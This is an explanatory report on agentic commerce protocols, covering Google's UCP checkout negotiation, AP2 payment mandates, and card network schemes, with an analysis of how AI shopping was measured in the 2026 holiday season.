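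Each capability links to a schema, a file that defines what data its messages contain. Before downloading the schema, the agent reverses the host name in the link and compares it with the capability's name. The name must equal the reversed host or begin with it, followed by a dot. If the schema for com.example.pay is on evil.example, the reversed host is example.evil, so the agent must reject the capability. The dot prevents the owner of example.com from defining functions for another company called examplecorp. Some honest mistakes also fail this check, such as a company storing the schema for com.example.pay on cdn.example.com, a server it uses for large files.

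According to the specification, the check "guarantees provenance, not trust". A fraudster who registers the domain bargain-lamps.example can publish a valid extension under that name and pass. The check confirms who controls the domain, but not whether the lamps exist or will be delivered. It can also fail to distinguish between companies that keep their files under one shared domain, as customers of some hosting services do. The specification therefore tells publishers to use only domains they fully control.

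The April version of the specification, UCP (2026), required agents to perform the check but stated only that they "should" reject a capability that failed. Agents now must reject it without downloading the schema. The change matters because agents use schemas to decide whether a message is valid, so a false schema could lead an agent to accept a checkout message that it ought to refuse.

### Agreeing on functions and versions

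UCP versions are identified by date. The agent first chooses a version of the whole protocol that both sides support, preferably the latest. A shop that has moved to the August version can keep a separate profile for agents that still use the April version.

The shop then compares the two lists of capabilities and keeps those that appear on both in exactly the same version. If the two sides share several versions of a capability, the latest one applies. Finally, the shop removes any extension that has lost the capability it extends, and repeats this step until there is nothing left to remove. For an invented shop and agent that both use the August protocol, the result could look like this:

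| Function | Shop | Agent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout | Yes | Yes | Active |
| Cart | Yes | No | Inactive |
| Discounts, an extension of checkout and cart | Yes | No | Inactive |
| Gift notes, another company's extension of the cart | Yes | Yes | Removed, because the cart is inactive |
| Gift wrapping, another company's extension of checkout | March and June versions | March version | Active in the March version |
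| Loyalty points, another company's extension of checkout | June version | February version | Inactive, because they share no version |

The shop accepts discount codes, but this agent has no way to send one, so a shopper with a code would have to buy on the shop's website to use it.

If the agent and the shop share no version of the protocol, or lack a capability required for the purchase, the shop returns an error. It can include a link to its website so that the shopper can finish the purchase there.

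A platform can support a new version without supporting everything in it. When Shopify announced that its storefronts supported the August version, it said the set of capabilities was the same and existing integrations needed no changes.

### The checkout session

The agent starts a purchase by asking the shop to open a checkout session for certain products and quantities. The shop replies with a session number, prices, a total and a status. It sends a new status whenever the session changes, and the agent has to act on it. The Universal Commerce Protocol's checkout specification defines six:

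| Status | Meaning | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| incomplete | Something is missing or wrong | Correct it and update the session |
| requires_escalation | The shopper has to provide or approve something | Fix what it can, then send the shopper to the shop's page |
| ready_for_complete | The shop has all the information it needs | Submit the order, once it has the required authorisation |
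| complete_in_progress | The shop has accepted the submission and is processing it | Wait and check for changes |
| completed | The shop has placed the order | Follow its progress |
| canceled | The session has expired or become invalid | Start again if the shopper still wants the goods |

In one of the specification's examples, a checkout has three problems. The phone number is in the wrong format, the shopper has to choose a delivery window that the agent cannot select, and the shop wants extra verification for orders over $500. For a $900 sofa, the agent should first correct the phone number itself, then send the shopper to the shop's site for the delivery window and the verification. Otherwise, the shopper might reach the site and find an error that the agent could have fixed.

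Shoppers must also see certain warnings. If a bakery marks an allergen notice as a "disclosure", the agent must show it next to the cake it refers to and must not let the shopper dismiss it. An agent that cannot display the notice properly must send the shopper to the bakery's own page.

If the connection drops just after the agent submits the sofa order, it may be unclear whether the shop received it, and a second order could cost the shopper another $900. UCP therefore attaches a unique key to the request. If the agent repeats the request with the same key, the shop can recognise it and return its original response. While the status is complete_in_progress, the agent may not change the session or submit a new order from it.

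A checkout can still fail after the session is marked ready. In *Seeking guidance on `complete_checkout` for agentic commerce platform*, a post on Shopify's developer forum, the company CartAI reported that its checkouts at live shops reached ready_for_complete, but the final request always failed with an error about a missing header for the buyer's IP address. This is one developer's account, and the cause may have been a simple omission.

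### The flower shop and its whole numbers

Handa and Gupta demonstrated the process with a sample flower shop that developers can run on their own computers. The shop's profile lists checkout, discounts and delivery, along with three payment handlers: Google Pay, Shop Pay and a dummy handler for tests.

The agent opens a session for one item with the product code "bouquet_roses" and does not send a price. The shop looks up the product and returns a price of 3500, which is in US cents ($35). The agent then updates the session with the discount code 10OFF. The shop takes off 10 per cent and returns a total of 3150, or $31.50.

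The agent calls the item "Red Rose", while the shop's reply lists it as "Bouquet of Red Roses". The shop evidently used the product code and ignored the agent's description. This keeps the shop's records consistent, but an agent with the wrong code would order the wrong flowers even if its description was right.

The demonstration is simpler than a real purchase. The session is ready before anyone has given a delivery address, there is no tax or delivery charge, and the demonstration ends before payment. It also uses the January message format, which later versions changed.

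UCP sends prices as whole numbers because computers usually store fractions in a form that cannot represent most decimals exactly. In many programming languages, 0.1 plus 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004. The error is tiny, but two systems that round at different points can end up a cent apart, and a payment check that requires identical totals would then fail. With whole cents, 3500 minus 350 is 3150 on every computer. The message also has to name the currency, since 3500 means 35 US dollars but 3,500 yen.

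Calculations in whole cents can still require rounding. Ten per cent of $34.55 is 345.5 cents, and the shop has to decide whether to round the half cent up or down. It then sends the agent the final total, so the agent does not have to repeat the calculation.

The current specification treats weights the same way. A shop can sell cheese in hundredths of a pound, so 2.00 lb becomes 200 steps. At $8 a pound, the price is 800 × 200 ÷ 100, or 1,600 cents. If the shop then cuts a piece of 1.90 lb, the price is 800 × 190 ÷ 100, or 1,520 cents. The shop records an adjustment to both the weight and the price, and the shopper gets 80 cents back.

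### Payment instruments and handlers

UCP separates the payment instrument, such as a particular Visa card, from the payment handler, which is a published set of instructions for processing an instrument. Google wrote the handler for Google Pay, for example. A shopper could use the same Visa card through Google Pay at one shop and through a payment processor's own handler at another.

A payment has three steps:

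1. The shop lists the handlers it accepts for this order and the settings for each, such as which card networks it takes. It must leave out unsuitable ones, for instance a pay-later plan when the cart contains a subscription.
2. The agent's software follows the chosen handler's instructions and obtains a token from the payment provider. The shop takes no part in this step.
3. The agent sends the shop the token and the handler's ID, and the shop charges the shopper through its payment provider.

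The agent's operator therefore does not normally need to handle the card number. At Adyen, a payment processor that supports UCP, the token works only once, so a thief could not use it for a second purchase.

Because of this separation, a payment company can introduce a new method by publishing a handler, without anyone redesigning the checkout. But the shopper can choose only among handlers that both the shop and the agent support. Although the standard allows many wallets, someone who uses Google's native checkout still pays with Google Pay.

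The bank may also want the cardholder to confirm a payment, perhaps with a code or in a banking app. If so, the shop changes the status to requires_escalation and sends a link to the bank's check. The agent must open the link for the shopper and then try again to complete the purchase.

### Order updates

Once the order exists, the shop sends updates to the agent. UCP's *Order Capability* divides an order into the items bought, their delivery, and adjustments such as refunds. It records delivery promises, such as "arrives by Tuesday", separately from delivery events, such as a parcel leaving the warehouse on Monday. If the parcel is late, the record shows both what the shop promised and what happened. Shops must sign these updates so the agent can check who sent them.

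Google's *Order lifecycle (post-purchase)* has shops count delivered items. If a shopper orders two mugs and one arrives, the status is "partial". It changes to "fulfilled" when both have arrived. If the shop reduces the quantity to zero, the status is "removed".

Shopify's *Order webhooks* explains that each update contains the full current state of the order, so an agent that misses one message can catch up from the next. The agent can also request the current state at any time.

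### How UCP works with MCP, A2A and AP2

UCP defines the content of messages between agents and shops, and shops can choose how to exchange them. A shop can offer checkout as a tool through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. It can have its own agent take orders through Agent2Agent (A2A), an open standard for communication between AI agents, or it can accept ordinary web requests. A shop can also embed its own checkout screen in the agent's app, which helps if the purchase includes an unusual step, such as designing a ring.

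Checkout has an optional extension, AP2, which provides signed evidence that the shopper authorised the purchase. An agent buying a lamp could send UCP messages through MCP and attach AP2 evidence, or it could use UCP without either.

### Versions and expansion

UCP's second version came out on 23 January 2026, twelve days after the first. In March, Google added functions for carts and catalogues, and the 8 April release made both a formal part of the standard. Fisher's *UCP v2026-04-08 Spec Update* counts 26 new features and six breaking changes, which can stop existing software from working. Fisher sees this as the release in which UCP "stops being a checkout-and-order protocol" and begins to cover commerce as a whole.

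The fourth release, on 25 August, prepared UCP for grocery shopping. Search Engine Journal's *UCP Releases Spec Update With Schema Changes* described tools for finding physical stores and their opening hours, ordering by weight, and paying in instalments or with several methods. It also noted that a function's inclusion in the standard does not mean shoppers can use it yet.

The same caution applies to Google's plans from March and May. The table shows how far they had come by early December 2026.

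| Addition | Announced | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cart and catalogue functions | March | In the standard since 8 April |
| Carts with several items | May | In use in Universal Cart in the US since October |
| Pay-later plans from Affirm and Klarna | May | The standard supports instalments, but it is unclear whether shoppers can use these two services in UCP checkout |
| Hotel booking | May | Available in Google's AI Mode, though perhaps not through UCP |
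| Food delivery | May | UCP specification in development |
| Checkout on YouTube | May | Unclear |
| Canada and Australia | May | Merchant hub not expected until 2027 |
| United Kingdom | May, for a later date | No start date known |

A Google product and the standard can develop separately, as hotel booking shows. On 27 August, according to PPC Land, Google added hotel booking with ten partners to AI Mode, the conversational version of Google Search. UCP's *Announcements* (2026) dates the first draft of the hotel booking capability to 25 September, almost a month later. Google may have used an unpublished version of the capability, which UCP allows by private agreement, or a different system. The group that wrote the draft includes Booking.com, Expedia, Hilton and Marriott.

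Work on food ordering is less advanced. The UCP project formed a group for it in July with DoorDash, Uber Eats, Toast and Block, the owner of Square. Google has invited restaurants to adopt UCP so that they can use it on Google's services "in the future". PPC Land reported that Google Maps had added food ordering through Square and Toast, but didn't say whether this uses UCP.

PPC Land's overview of UCP from September includes YouTube among the places where Google's version runs, but gives no launch date.

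Rijo reported in October that the UCP hub in Merchant Center won't be available in Canada and Australia until 2027. Google might admit selected retailers there before then, but most shops would have trouble joining without the hub's tools.

### UCP and the Agentic Commerce Protocol

UCP has an older rival. OpenAI and the payment company Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) on 29 September 2025, together with a checkout feature in ChatGPT. Under both protocols, an agent can open a checkout, update it and submit an order, while the shop remains the seller. They differ more in what surrounds the checkout:

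| | UCP | ACP as first designed |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Catalogue, cart, checkout, account linking and order updates | Mainly checkout |
| How the agent learns about a shop | It reads the profile on the shop's website | The shop applies and submits its catalogue |
| Functions | Each shop chooses capabilities and extensions | A fixed set of checkout operations |
| Versions | The two sides look for one they share | The agent's request names one version |
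| Payment | Any handler that both sides support | The shop's payment processor issues a token for the purchase |

xpay's *UCP*, a software vendor's guide, adds that UCP stands out for its standard method of signing requests and its built-in support for MCP, A2A and embedded checkouts.

Because UCP is flexible, two shops can both support it and still offer an agent different functions, as the discount code example showed. A fixed set of operations is easier to build and test, but harder to adapt to a grocer that sells by weight or a hotel that takes a deposit.

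The difference between UCP and ACP in how agents find shops is smaller in practice than in theory. Under UCP, a new agent could read a shop's profile and try to buy without prior contact. But a shop still has to apply to Google before it can sell through native checkout, and PPC Land describes a similar arrangement for ACP.

A shop can also support both protocols. If all 50 shops in the opening example did so, and each of the 50 agents used only one protocol, the shops would have to build 100 connections and the agents 50. The total of 150 is 50% more than a single standard would require, but still far below 2,500.

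## Payment mandates: how an agent proves it may pay

An agent can send a shop an order through UCP, but the order alone does not prove that the shopper agreed to it. Card systems assume that a person clicked "Buy". If an agent orders $180 running shoes and the cardholder later disputes the charge, there may have been no click.

That leaves three questions: whether the shopper authorised the purchase, whether it matches what the shopper wanted, and who can prove what happened if the shopper, the shop and the bank disagree. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lists similar questions and answers them with the mandate, a signed record of what the shopper allowed. AP2 supplies this evidence, but card networks decide who bears the loss.

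A digital signature depends on a pair of keys. The signer uses a private key to sign a file, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If someone changes even one character of the file afterwards, the check fails.

### What the two mandates contain

The current version of AP2, 0.2, has two kinds of mandate. The checkout mandate covers what the shopper buys, and the payment mandate covers how they pay. Each can be open or closed. An open mandate sets conditions for a future purchase, such as a maximum price, while a closed mandate authorises one particular purchase.

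The shopping agent finds the goods and prepares both mandates. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, holds the card details. The shopper approves the mandates on a "trusted surface", a screen run by software without an AI model. One company can fill several of these roles. Google, for instance, makes both Gemini and Google Wallet.

| | Checkout mandate | Payment mandate |
|---|---|---|
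| Contents when closed | The shop's signed checkout, with the goods, prices and terms | The shop to pay, the amount, the currency and the card or other payment method |
| Possible conditions when open | Acceptable products, quantities and shops | Limits on the amount, dates, payees, payment methods and repeat purchases |
| Who checks it | The shop | The credential provider, the shop's payment processor and, where involved, the card network |
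| Who signs the receipt | The shop | The payment processor |

The two mandates are linked by a hash, a short code calculated from a file. If anything in the file changes, so does the hash. In AP2's sample purchase, the shop signs a checkout for a pair of women's size 9 sneakers at $199, and both mandates contain the hash of that checkout. If the shop raised the price to $209 or switched the size, the new checkout would have a different hash and the mandates would no longer match it.

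The hash also protects the shopper's privacy. The credential provider can see that the shopper is paying $199 to a certain shop, but it does not need to know that the order is for sneakers. It also cannot work out the order by hashing everything in the shop's catalogue, because the shop's signature adds random data. In a dispute, someone can compare the two mandates to confirm that they belong to the same purchase.

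When a shop uses UCP, the checkout mandate must include the shop's signature on the terms. According to UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, the signature from the agent's side then covers the shop's signature as well. This makes it hard for the shop to claim later that it offered a different price, or for the agent's company to claim that it accepted different terms.

### Whose key signs

AP2 allows two ways of signing for the shopper. In the first, an organisation trusted by shops and banks, such as a card issuer, gives the shopper a digital credential. The shopper's wallet or phone holds the credential's private key and uses it to sign each mandate once the shopper approves it. The shopper can use the same credential with many agents.

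In the second, the company that provides the agent shows the mandate to the shopper, gets their consent, and signs with its own key. This is simpler because the shopper needs no special credential. But the signature proves only that the company recorded the shopper's consent, so shops and banks have to trust that the company asked properly. They also have to decide whether to trust each new agent company. AP2 requires these companies to keep the signing key where the AI model can't access it.

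The agent has a key of its own for purchases made while the shopper is away:

| Mandate | Human present | Human not present |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Not needed | The shopper's key or the agent company's key |
| Closed | The shopper's key or the agent company's key | The agent's own key |

### Human present and human not present

When the shopper is present, they see the final order and approve it directly. Suppose an agent has put a $60 lamp in a cart. The shop signs the checkout, the agent prepares both mandates, and the trusted surface displays them. The shopper approves, perhaps with a fingerprint, which creates the signatures. The credential provider checks the payment mandate and issues a payment token. The agent passes the token and the checkout mandate to the shop, which checks that the order has not changed before starting the payment. Finally, the payment processor checks that the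 token is meant for this order.

This produces better records than an ordinary online purchase, but AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* notes that a traditional checkout can often replace it, because the shopper approves the final order either way.

Mandates matter more when the shopper is not present. Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* introduced payments without the shopper present as part of version 0.2 of the protocol in April 2026. The shopper approves open mandates in advance, and the agent later signs closed ones for a specific order. The shop and the payment companies receive both and check that the order meets the conditions in the open mandates. Each open mandate also names the agent's public key, so a thief who copied the mandate could not use it without the agent's private key.

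If the shop or the credential provider cannot tell whether an order meets a condition, it can return an error that brings the shopper back to approve the purchase, as AP2's *Flow Examples* explains.

The first version of AP2, from September 2025, used some different names. Its Cart Mandate recorded the shopper's approval of an exact cart and corresponds to today's closed checkout mandate. Its Intent Mandate held instructions given in advance, which version 0.2 divides between the open checkout and open payment mandates. The Payment Mandate kept its name but now authorises the payment. In the first version, according to Zinc's *What is AP2*, it showed the card network that an agent was involved and referred to the other two mandates. Many articles still use the old names, and FARIGATE, a project that builds software to check mandates, warns developers about the difference.

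### Two concert tickets

One of AP2's own examples is a shopper who wants two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale, "close to the main stage", for no more than $1,000. Suppose that it is Wednesday and the sale opens on Friday at 10 a.m. The agent has to repeat the task back to the shopper, who then approves it on the trusted surface. The wishes turn into conditions as follows:

| What the shopper wants | Condition in the open mandates | Can a machine check it? |
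|---|---|---|
| Two tickets | A quantity of 2 | Yes |
| This concert | A list of acceptable product codes | Yes, if the codes exist by Wednesday |
| The official seller | A list of acceptable shops and payees | Yes |
| No more than $1,000 | A maximum payment of 100,000 cents | Yes |
| After the sale opens | An earliest and a latest payment date | Yes |
| Close to the stage | None | No |

On Friday the agent finds two tickets at $430 each, with a fee of $45 per ticket. The total of $950 is within the limit, so the agent signs the closed mandates. The credential provider checks the amount, payee and date, and the seller checks the product codes and quantity. If the fee were $75 per ticket, the total would be $1,010 and the credential provider would have to refuse. The limit applies to the whole payment, so the agent cannot get around it by choosing tickets with a low price and high fees.

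The open payment mandate also contains a hash of the open checkout mandate, so the agent can't use the $1,000 permission to buy something else, such as headphones from the same seller.

Product codes are harder to handle because AP2's standard condition for goods lists exact codes, and a seller may not publish any before the sale opens. If the agent leaves this condition out, the mandate no longer limits the quantity or names the concert, so it would also allow two tickets to another show from the same seller. The seller can require the shopper to come back and confirm, but the tickets may have sold out by then.

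There is no standard condition for "close to the stage." The agent could turn it into a list of codes for the five nearest seating sections, and the seller could check that. But a seat behind a pillar in one of those sections would also pass. The two seats might also be apart. AP2's suggested method for matching items to a list would accept one ticket in section 101 and one in section 105, although another line in the documentation seems to rule this out.

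Developers can define new conditions, such as "adjacent seats in the first ten rows", but the seller's software has to support them because AP2 treats any unrecognised condition as a failure. This is safer than ignoring the condition, but it could stop a purchase the shopper would have been happy with.

Even the price limit depends on programs using the same unit. AP2 defines the limit in whole cents, yet one example in its documentation sets it at "100.50", which looks like a dollar amount. If the agent wrote 100000 and the credential provider's software read the number as dollars, the shopper's limit would rise from $1,000 to $100,000.

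The agent must also avoid buying twice. If it sends the order for section 104 and gets no reply, it may not try section 105 under the same mandate until it receives a signed rejection. Otherwise, both orders could go through and the shopper would have four tickets. Waiting for the rejection slows the purchase, and popular concerts can sell out in minutes. AP2 allows credential providers to reject overlapping orders but does not require them to, so the protection depends partly on the agent's software.

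AP2 recommends that an open mandate expire as soon as the task allows. Its sample mandates last one hour. The ticket mandate would have to last at least two days, during which the shopper might buy tickets elsewhere and forget about the mandate. The documentation therefore recommends that agents send shoppers notifications and let them view and manage their active mandates.

### What a mandate adds, and its main limit

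Other ways of giving an agent access to money already exist. In the ticket example, they would compare with a mandate as follows:

| Method | What it does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Saved card | Lets the agent pay | Whether the shopper agreed to this purchase |
| Spending limit of $1,000 | Caps the loss | What the agent may buy |
| One-time card token | Hides the card number and works only once | Which tickets the shopper wanted |
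| Written instruction to the agent | Can express any wish, including good seats | Whether the agent followed it, since the seller and the bank cannot check |
| Mandate | Lets the seller and the payment companies check signed conditions | Whether the agent chose well |

AP2 combines several of these methods. A mandate can contain a spending limit, and the credential provider usually issues a token after checking the mandate. The mandate also links the permission, the order and the payment in a way that others can check.

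A mandate's main limit is that it proves only what someone signed, not that the agent made a good choice. Suppose the agent buys two back-row tickets for $950 when better seats are available for $800. The quantity, seller and total all meet the conditions, so every check succeeds. AP2's documentation acknowledges this and says the protocol only limits the damage from a bad choice. It also assumes that developers cannot reliably stop malicious text from misleading an agent, so software outside the AI model has to check the conditions.

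A mandate could also be little help in the resulting dispute. The shopper asked for seats near the stage, but version 0.2 has no standard field for the shopper's own words. If the agent left that request out of the conditions, the signed record would show only two tickets and a maximum of $1,000. To prove what they had asked for, the shopper would need the chat history, which the agent's company would probably hold. The signature also does not show that the shopper read the conditions carefully, and its legal force is a separate question.

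### The move to the FIDO Alliance

On 28 April 2026, Google released version 0.2 of AP2 and announced that it was donating the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association best known for passkeys. Passkeys let people sign in with a fingerprint or a phone's screen lock instead of a password. Google said the move would keep AP2 "platform-agnostic and community-led".

FIDO Alliance (2026) assigned the work to two groups. The first deals with how people authorise agents and how services recognise those agents. Its chairs come from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, and its vice-chairs from Amazon, Google and Okta. The second deals with payments, including AP2, and has chairs from Mastercard and Visa. The alliance described AP2 as an initial foundation that its members would review and develop, so the final standard could differ considerably from version 0.2.

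Mastercard contributed a second framework, Verifiable Intent, developed with Google. Nishant Kaushik, FIDO's chief technology officer, explains that AP2 standardises how the parties define and communicate the shopper's consent, while Verifiable Intent standardises the evidence of it. In the ticket example, AP2 would carry the $1,000 limit from the agent to the credential provider, and Verifiable Intent would let the card's issuer independently confirm that the shopper set it. The two overlap because AP2 mandates are also signed evidence, and part of FIDO's job is to make them work together.

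Nawrocki (2026), in *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, was more sceptical, writing that the donation "helps ensure Google remains deeply embedded in this emerging space". Google holds two of the leading positions in the first group, but the two largest card networks run the payments group, which will decide what happens to AP2. Google probably gave up some control in return for a better chance that banks would adopt its design.

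Public progress since then has been slow. As of early December 2026, FIDO does not appear to have published a draft standard based on AP2, and AP2's current version is still 0.2. In September, FIDO's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that the question of who is really behind an agent's transaction, and how anyone could confirm it, "remains unresolved".

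FIDO and a European project called WE BUILD see the EU's planned government-backed digital identity wallets as a basis for trust in agents, according to *EUDI Wallet provides baseline target for standards to enable agentic commerce* (McConvey, 2026). Such a wallet might hold the shopper's signing key, so a shop would not have to rely on the agent's company.

EMVCo, the technical body for card payment standards, has released its own draft framework for card payments by agents and asked for feedback. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reported that the framework would give the companies involved in a card payment access to information about what the consumer authorised. The payment mandate has much the same purpose. If the two designs develop separately, banks may have to support both. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advised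 merchants not to wait for a single winning protocol, because there probably won't be one.

### The card networks' own schemes

Visa and Mastercard also have schemes, which deal with different parts of the problem. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, launched in October 2025, helps a shop's server check which agent is contacting it by verifying the agent's signature on its web requests. *Protocol Deep Dive*, a guide to the competing standards, contrasts this with AP2, which records what the shopper authorised. Mastercard Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, concentrates on the card. Mastercard registers the agent and gives it a card token to use. A single purchase could use AP2 together with a network's scheme. For the concert tickets, Visa's scheme could show the seller that the order came from a recognised agent, Mastercard's could tie the card token to that agent, and an AP2 mandate would add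 the limit of two tickets and $1,000. Visa announced live agentic transactions in July 2026 (Birch, 2026, *Trust Me, I'm an Agent*). In September, *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (McConvey, 2026) reported that the two networks were working with the payment company Ant International to make their systems compatible.

### What Google has shipped

For most of its first year, AP2 had many supporters but little visible use. On 28 July 2026, the website analysis company Lumar classed it as in "early pilots" and found no verified use in a live product outside Google. Universal Cart's native checkout does not need AP2, because the shopper places the order on Google's screen. According to AP2's documentation, shops should use UCP for such purchases and add AP2 if they want agents to buy while the shopper is away.

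Google's own product Tasks, formerly Gemini Spark, began making payments through AP2 on 17 November. Since Gemini asks for approval before it shares payment details, these appear to be human-present purchases. It is unclear which version of AP2 Google uses, whether the shopper's approval creates both mandates, and whether the signing key belongs to the shopper or to Google. If the key is Google's, a shop has to take Google's word for the approval instead of getting proof from the shopper.

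Google has therefore put AP2 into use for the case that an ordinary checkout could often handle. The harder case, which Google presented in April and May, does not seem to be available to the public.

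## Delegation: when an agent has made the purchase, and how often that happens

Gemini's Tasks mode can compare chargers, choose one and fill in the checkout, but it waits for the shopper's approval before it buys. People could reasonably attribute the purchase to either the agent or the shopper, and companies that measure AI shopping classify such purchases differently. That is one reason estimates of AI's role in the 2026 holiday season range from about a fifth of spending to about one order in 6,000.

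### Degrees of delegation

Shoppers can hand over a little of a purchase or nearly all of it. For a $40 phone charger, the scale looks like this:

| What the software does | Example | What the shopper still does |
|---|---|---|
| Advises | Recommends a charger | Chooses, orders and pays |
| Watches and alerts | Reports that a saved charger now costs $32 | Decides whether to buy, and pays |
| Fills the cart | Finds a charger and puts it in a shop's cart | Checks the cart and pays |
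| Pays after a confirmation | Fills in the checkout, shows the total and orders once the shopper agrees | Approves the purchase |
| Pays alone under conditions set earlier | Buys a 65-watt charger if one drops below $35 this week | Sets the conditions |

An order is agentic if the agent itself placed it, with or without a final confirmation. If an agent fills a cart and the shopper then pays for it, the order is not agentic, even if the agent chose everything in it.

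The scale combines how much the software decides with whether a person approves the payment, and the two don't always go together. A monthly cat food subscription charges the card without anyone approving each payment, though its software decides nothing. An agent that compares thirty laptops and then needs one tap to pay has decided a great deal, even though a person approves the payment.

Google's features fall at almost every point on the scale:

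| Google feature | Degree of delegation | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Card suggestions in Universal Cart | Advises | Announced in May as part of the cart |
| Compatibility check for computer parts | Advises | Announced in May, absent from the October launch post |
| Price and stock alerts in Universal Cart | Watches and alerts | Launched 15 October |
| UCP's cart function for agents | Fills the cart | In the standard since April |
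| Agentic checkout for tracked items | Pays after a confirmation | Launched in November 2025 |
| Purchases in Gemini's Tasks mode | Pays after a confirmation | Launched 17 November |
| Purchases within limits set in advance | Pays alone | Presented in May, apparently not available to the public |

Universal Cart's own checkout does not appear in the table because it involves no delegation. The shopper picks the goods, adds them to the cart and taps "Pay with GPay", much as they would on any shop's website.

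### How far Universal Cart is agentic

On its own, the cart only monitors products and sends alerts. Price trackers such as CamelCamelCamel also check prices day and night, and few people would call them agents, so Google would have a weak case if it defined an agent as software that takes actions and counted these checks as actions. It could argue more strongly that the cart belongs to a larger system. Google described the whole package as a foundation for agentic commerce, and other software can build on the same protocol.

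"Agentic" suits Tasks better than Universal Cart, where the shopper does most of the work and the software helps. The shopper still taps to approve a purchase in Tasks, but approval doesn't rule out delegation. If a human assistant finds a hotel, calls to ask "Shall I take it at $180?" and then books the room, the assistant has made the booking, even though the traveller could have refused.

Shops cannot easily see this distinction. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) is a page of live statistics from a company that screens online orders for fraud. It defines an agentic order as one that an agent completes "from finding the product to paying for it". But it lists Google's orders as arriving through UCP, which also carries orders from shoppers who pick a product themselves and tap the Buy button in Search. Forter may therefore be counting some purchases that a person chose and paid for. Google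 accounts for only about 2 per cent of the agentic orders Forter counts, so the effect on the total would be small.

### Visits, influence and orders

News reports on AI shopping often mix three measures:

| Measure | What it counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI-referred visits | People who click a link in an AI service and arrive at a shop's site | A shopper follows a chatbot's link to a charger, then leaves |
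| AI-influenced sales | Purchases in which AI played some part | A shopper reads an AI summary of reviews and buys the charger the next day |
| Agentic orders | Purchases that an agent placed | A shopper approves the total and the agent orders the charger |

Of these, influence varies most with what a company chooses to count. A company that counts only shoppers who came from a chatbot will get a modest total. If it also counts everyone who saw an AI-generated recommendation on the shop's own site, the total could include a large part of online retail.

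The e-commerce platform commercetools reported that traffic from AI shopping agents quadrupled in a month (Lagonsin, 2026, *AI shopping traffic quadruples in commercetools Black Week*). This traffic consists of software loading pages, and most of it may never lead to a checkout. The security company HUMAN Security found that 86.6 per cent of agent traffic in August 2025 went to product and search pages.

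Archie Abrams, Shopify's vice president of product, told Indig in *Special episode* (2026) that "AI orders" in the third quarter were 3.3 times their level a year earlier, from a small base. That term could mean orders placed by agents, orders placed by people who followed a chatbot's link, or both.

### The 2026 holiday figures

Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) has the most detailed figures on visits. International Business Times' *AI Shopping Agents Took Black Friday by Storm* (2026) reports Salesforce's estimates. Landymore's *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (2026) repeats a total for agentic orders that Stripe gave The New York Times.

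These companies all sell services to merchants and benefit if merchants conclude that AI shopping calls for new tools, so their impressive growth rates deserve some caution. Adobe sells analytics and marketing software, Salesforce sells software for online shops and AI agents, and Forter sells fraud screening. Stripe processes payments, as does Adyen (2026), which handled $49 billion over the Black Friday weekend. Forter follows its statistics with advice not to block agents and a free check of whether a shop is ready for them. Stripe's total is harder to dismiss as marketing, because it makes the business look small.

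| Company | Measure | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe | AI-referred visits | Clicks on links to US retail sites, Cyber Monday | Up 91% on 2025 |
| Salesforce | AI-referred visits | Traffic to retailers around Black Friday and Cyber Monday | Up 123% |
| Salesforce | AI-influenced sales | Forecast for global spending in Cyber Week | $75.8 billion of $357 billion |
| Stripe | Agentic orders | Orders by agents that Stripe recorded, Black Friday to Cyber Monday | $20 million |
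| Forter | Agentic orders | Orders at merchants in its global network, 26–30 November | 197 times the 2025 peak season |

In Adobe's data, which cover more than a trillion visits to US retail sites, AI-referred visits on Cyber Monday 2026 were 14.7 times their level two years earlier. This implies that growth, though still fast, slowed from almost eightfold in 2025 to less than twofold in 2026.

These visits were also 72 per cent more likely than others to end in a purchase. If 3 in 100 ordinary visits led to a sale, about 5 in 100 from AI services would. The advantage in 2025 was 17 per cent. This doesn't show that AI persuaded people to buy, because someone who has already compared six chargers with a chatbot and clicks on one is closer to a purchase than someone who taps an advert on social media. As people do more of their comparing with chatbots, a larger share of visits from chatbot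 links should end in a purchase, even if the same people buy the same things.

Adobe's method also misses purchases made through native checkout, because it counts clicks to retail sites and the shopper never visits the retailer's site. If Universal Cart succeeded through native checkout, some AI shopping would disappear from Adobe's visit figures.

Salesforce's forecast attributed about 21 per cent of global Cyber Week spending to AI. The marketing publication Agile Brand Guide's *The First Agentic Holiday Season* (2026) reported that one in five shoppers started their Cyber Week shopping with AI. The two figures are similar, but starting a search with AI is different from buying because of it. It also reported that sales at brands with AI shopping agents grew 69 per cent faster than at traditional retailers. If sales at traditional retailers grew by 10 per cent, sales at those brands would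 have grown by about 17 per cent. Brands that were already growing quickly may also have been the first to install such tools.

In Forter's data, agents' orders averaged $218, against $98 for direct purchases. Agents also book travel, at an average of $509 an order, and a few expensive purchases raise the mean. Over the 90 days to 29 November, the average agentic order was $237, but 72 per cent of orders were for less than $200. People who try a new payment method early may also have more money to spend. For these reasons, the difference does not show that agents make people spend more.

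### Agents' share of all orders

Stripe's $20 million is the best starting point for estimating a share, because it is an amount and not a growth rate. Landymore compared it with the $40 billion that Stripe processed over the same weekend in 2025, which gives one dollar in 2,000, or 0.05 per cent. But the two figures come from different years. If Stripe's total grew by 20 per cent to $48 billion, the share would be one dollar in 2,400.

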